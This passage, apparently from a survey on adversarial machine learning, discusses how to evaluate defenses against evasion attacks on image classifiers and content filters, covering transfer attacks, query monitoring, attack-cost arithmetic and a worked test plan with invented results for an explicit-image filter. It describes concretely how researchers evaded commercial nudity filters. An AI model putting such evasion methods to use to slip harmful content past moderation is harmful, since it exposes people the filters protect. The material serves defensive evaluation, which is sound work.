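A defense that fails against a white-box attacker might still stop an attacker who doesn't have the model's weights. Mahmood and colleagues tested this on nine defenses in 2020, using the attack described earlier, which trains a substitute model on the defended model's outputs. They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the training images and compared each defense's accuracy with that of an undefended network under the same attack.

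Against an attacker with all the training images, seven of the nine defenses improved accuracy by less than 25 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and seven did so on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of grayscale pictures of clothing. Buffer Zones, which rejects an image unless several classifiers agree, had the largest gain on CIFAR-10, at 66.7 points, but it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 17 points.

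Tramèr and colleagues had already broken four of the nine defenses with white-box attacks. The table shows how those four did against the weaker attackers, compared with no defense.

| Defense | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| The Odds are Odd | 19.3 points better on average | 2.3 points better on average |
| Error-correcting codes | Worse, except when the attacker had 1% of the data | 6.8 points better on average |
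| Ensemble Diversity | Slightly worse | About the same |
| k-Winners-Take-All | About the same or slightly worse | About the same or slightly worse |

For three of the four defenses, keeping the weights secret made little difference. The Odds are Odd helped on CIFAR-10, perhaps because it is a detector, and the attacker gets no label for training the substitute when it rejects an image. But Mahmood and colleagues used the same procedure against every defense. An attacker who knew about the detector's noise test could try to match a natural image's scores on the substitute, so even the 19.3 points may be too optimistic.

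PubDef, a defense from 2023, is built for a narrower threat model, in which the attacker can only transfer adversarial examples from public models. It trains a classifier on examples made with some of those models. An adaptive attacker within this threat model would look for public models and attack methods that the training left out, or combine several models. The threat model also excludes queries, which many commercial services allow. Zhang and colleagues write that defenses against transfer have been fruitless so far, but they tested commercial models, so their results provide little evidence about PubDef. They also point out that an attacker can try many versions of an image through a private account before using one in public. If a defense stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

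Query monitoring also relies on the attacker's limits. Eykholt and colleagues found that existing attacks send conspicuous queries, which simple checks can detect before the attack succeeds. They object that the adaptive standard stops defenders from using this weakness. But a defender can include monitoring in the defense, as long as the test includes an attacker who knows about it and spreads queries across many accounts. Monitoring does not help against a transfer attack that never queries the target.

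Someone choosing a phishing detector needs results against both realistic and stronger attacks, because results against one attacker can be a poor guide to results against another. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti (2024), in *Multi-SpacePhish*, found that some detectors withstood the most realistic attacks tested. When they combined stronger kinds of change, the detection rate fell from 0.95 to 0.

### Reasons to keep the worst case

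Attackers may be able to obtain a model that its developer tries to keep secret. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps that use machine learning, which found that 41% of the apps did not protect their models at all. Attackers may not need a copy of the model, since Zhang and colleagues' attacks transferred from public models.

The attacker's effort is also irrelevant to some reasons for studying adversarial examples. Rando and colleagues distinguish research on real security problems from research aimed at understanding machine learning, and want researchers to state which they are doing. If researchers want to know whether a network correctly classifies every image near a photograph of a truck, a mistake counts no matter how hard it was to find. Gilmer and colleagues note that small-perturbation tests began as a toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over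 to other problems. So far they mostly haven't, which limits what such tests can show about security.

Even when the decision to deploy a defense is based on realistic risks, it can depend on testing with a strong attack. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison, based on a ten-step attack, in which a defended network was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. If a stronger attack lowered the defended network's accuracy further, attackers would have to be present more often to justify the defense.

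### Defenses that raise the cost

Many security measures only make attacks harder, and that can be enough. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that a defense is worth having even if it works only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. The claim should then be that the defense makes attacks harder, and its developers should report what resources the easiest attack they could find requires.

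Suppose an attack costs $F$ to develop and succeeds $N$ times before it stops working. If each attempt costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the average cost of a success is

$$\frac{F}{N}+\frac{c}{p}$$

For example, a spammer might spend $1,000 developing an attack that gets 10,000 posts through. Each attempt costs 2 cents and succeeds 5% of the time. Each successful post then costs 10 cents for development and 40 cents for attempts, or 50 cents in total. A defense that halves the success rate raises the total to 90 cents. Updating the filter so often that each attack gets only 200 posts through would instead raise it from 50 cents to $5.40.

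Researchers rarely measure such costs. Of 88 papers on attacks and defenses at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, Apruzzese and colleagues found only three that gave a cost in money, and none that counted people's time. The number of queries is a poor substitute for these measures. In the phishing contest, the team that used the fewest queries submitted its solution last, and the team that came third submitted first.

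Estimates of how much computation an attacker needs also depend on which attack is tested. Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built 576 attacks from interchangeable parts and compared them under threat models that accounted for computation. Which attacks performed best depended heavily on the data, the model and the threat model. An evaluation that measures the computation used by one standard attack could therefore miss another that needs much less.

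AI tools may be lowering the development cost. In 2022 Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that the expensive part for criminals was engineering a tool that could produce varied attacks without an obvious signature, not optimizing an adversarial example. Coding agents can do much of that kind of engineering. If an agent reduced the spammer's development cost from $1,000 to $20, the cost per post would fall from $5.40 back to 50 cents, even with the frequent updates.

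The agents tested in March 2025 cost less than $4 per attempt, but they had the defense's code and usually failed on real research code. This is good evidence that attacks on published defenses have become cheaper to try, but weaker evidence about hosted systems, where an attacker doesn't have the code.

### Recent attacks on deployed filters

Zhang and colleagues tested two commercial services that detect sexually explicit images. Both had flagged ten such images with average confidence above 98%. The researchers used public models to create 100 altered versions designed to be classified as dolls or teddy bears, changing no pixel value by more than 8 levels. Neither service flagged any of the altered images.

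Query-based attacks may be less dangerous than papers suggest. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that studies had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It found that the attacks worked less well when run directly against commercial cloud services, and it attributes the gap to common mistakes in earlier experiments.

Researchers ran these attacks as demonstrations, and none was caught in real use. Zhang and colleagues still write that their attacks might start to appear in the wild. The demonstrations show that an attacker without access to a model's weights can defeat some deployed filters, but not how often this happens.

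### Choosing the attacker for a content filter

Suppose a social network blocks sexually explicit images with a classifier that it adapted from a public image model and retrains every week. Users learn only whether a post went through, and the network suspends an account after 20 blocked uploads. The operator could choose an attacker to test against as follows.

1. **Decide what the altered input must still do.** Viewers must recognize the picture as explicit. The attacker can therefore crop it, add a border or cover parts of it, and can start from any explicit image.
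2. **List what the attacker could learn.** The operator assumes that the attacker knows the filter's design, the public model and the suspension rule, but not the current weights.
3. **Set limits that the system enforces.** If an attacker can obtain 100 accounts a week, they get at most 2,000 blocked uploads. The operator cannot limit computation on the attacker's own machines.
4. **Build the strongest attack within those limits.** The testers start with transfer attacks from the public model and use the uploads to refine them. They also include people who know how users evade filters.
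5. **Test across an update.** The testers first resubmit the old images to the new version, then start the attack again from the beginning.
6. **Run a white-box attack as well.** This shows how much protection would remain if the weights leaked.

The results might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Attack | Explicit images blocked |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Cropping, borders and stickers added by hand | 81% |
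| Transfer from the public model, no test uploads | 70% |
| Best attack with 2,000 blocked uploads | 45% |
| Images from that attack, resubmitted after the update | 75% |
| The same attack, restarted after the update | 46% |
| White-box attack | 2% |

The operator should report 45% as the result for the chosen attacker and treat it as an upper bound. Retraining stops many of the old images but barely affects an attacker who starts again, so its value depends on how long it takes to rebuild the attack. If rebuilding takes five days, the attacker can use the new attack for only two days before the next weekly update. If an agent can rebuild it in an hour, the update gives almost no protection.

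*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) criticizes earlier reviews for ignoring that modern models change over time. The operator can measure the benefit of such changes only by letting the attacker respond to them.

The attacker's purpose matters too. A spammer needs thousands of posts to get through, so frequent updates might make the attack unprofitable. Someone posting intimate pictures of a former partner may need only one to get through, so an update several days later comes too late. When testing against that attacker, the operator should measure the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds, and include human review and the removal of copies.

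The white-box result shows that the filter depends almost entirely on keeping its weights secret. The operator should restrict access to them, prepare a replacement based on a different model, and check that attacks on the old filter do not transfer to the new one. If the network's logs later show one attacker using 500 accounts a week, the operator should raise the limit in step 3 to 10,000 blocked uploads and repeat the test.
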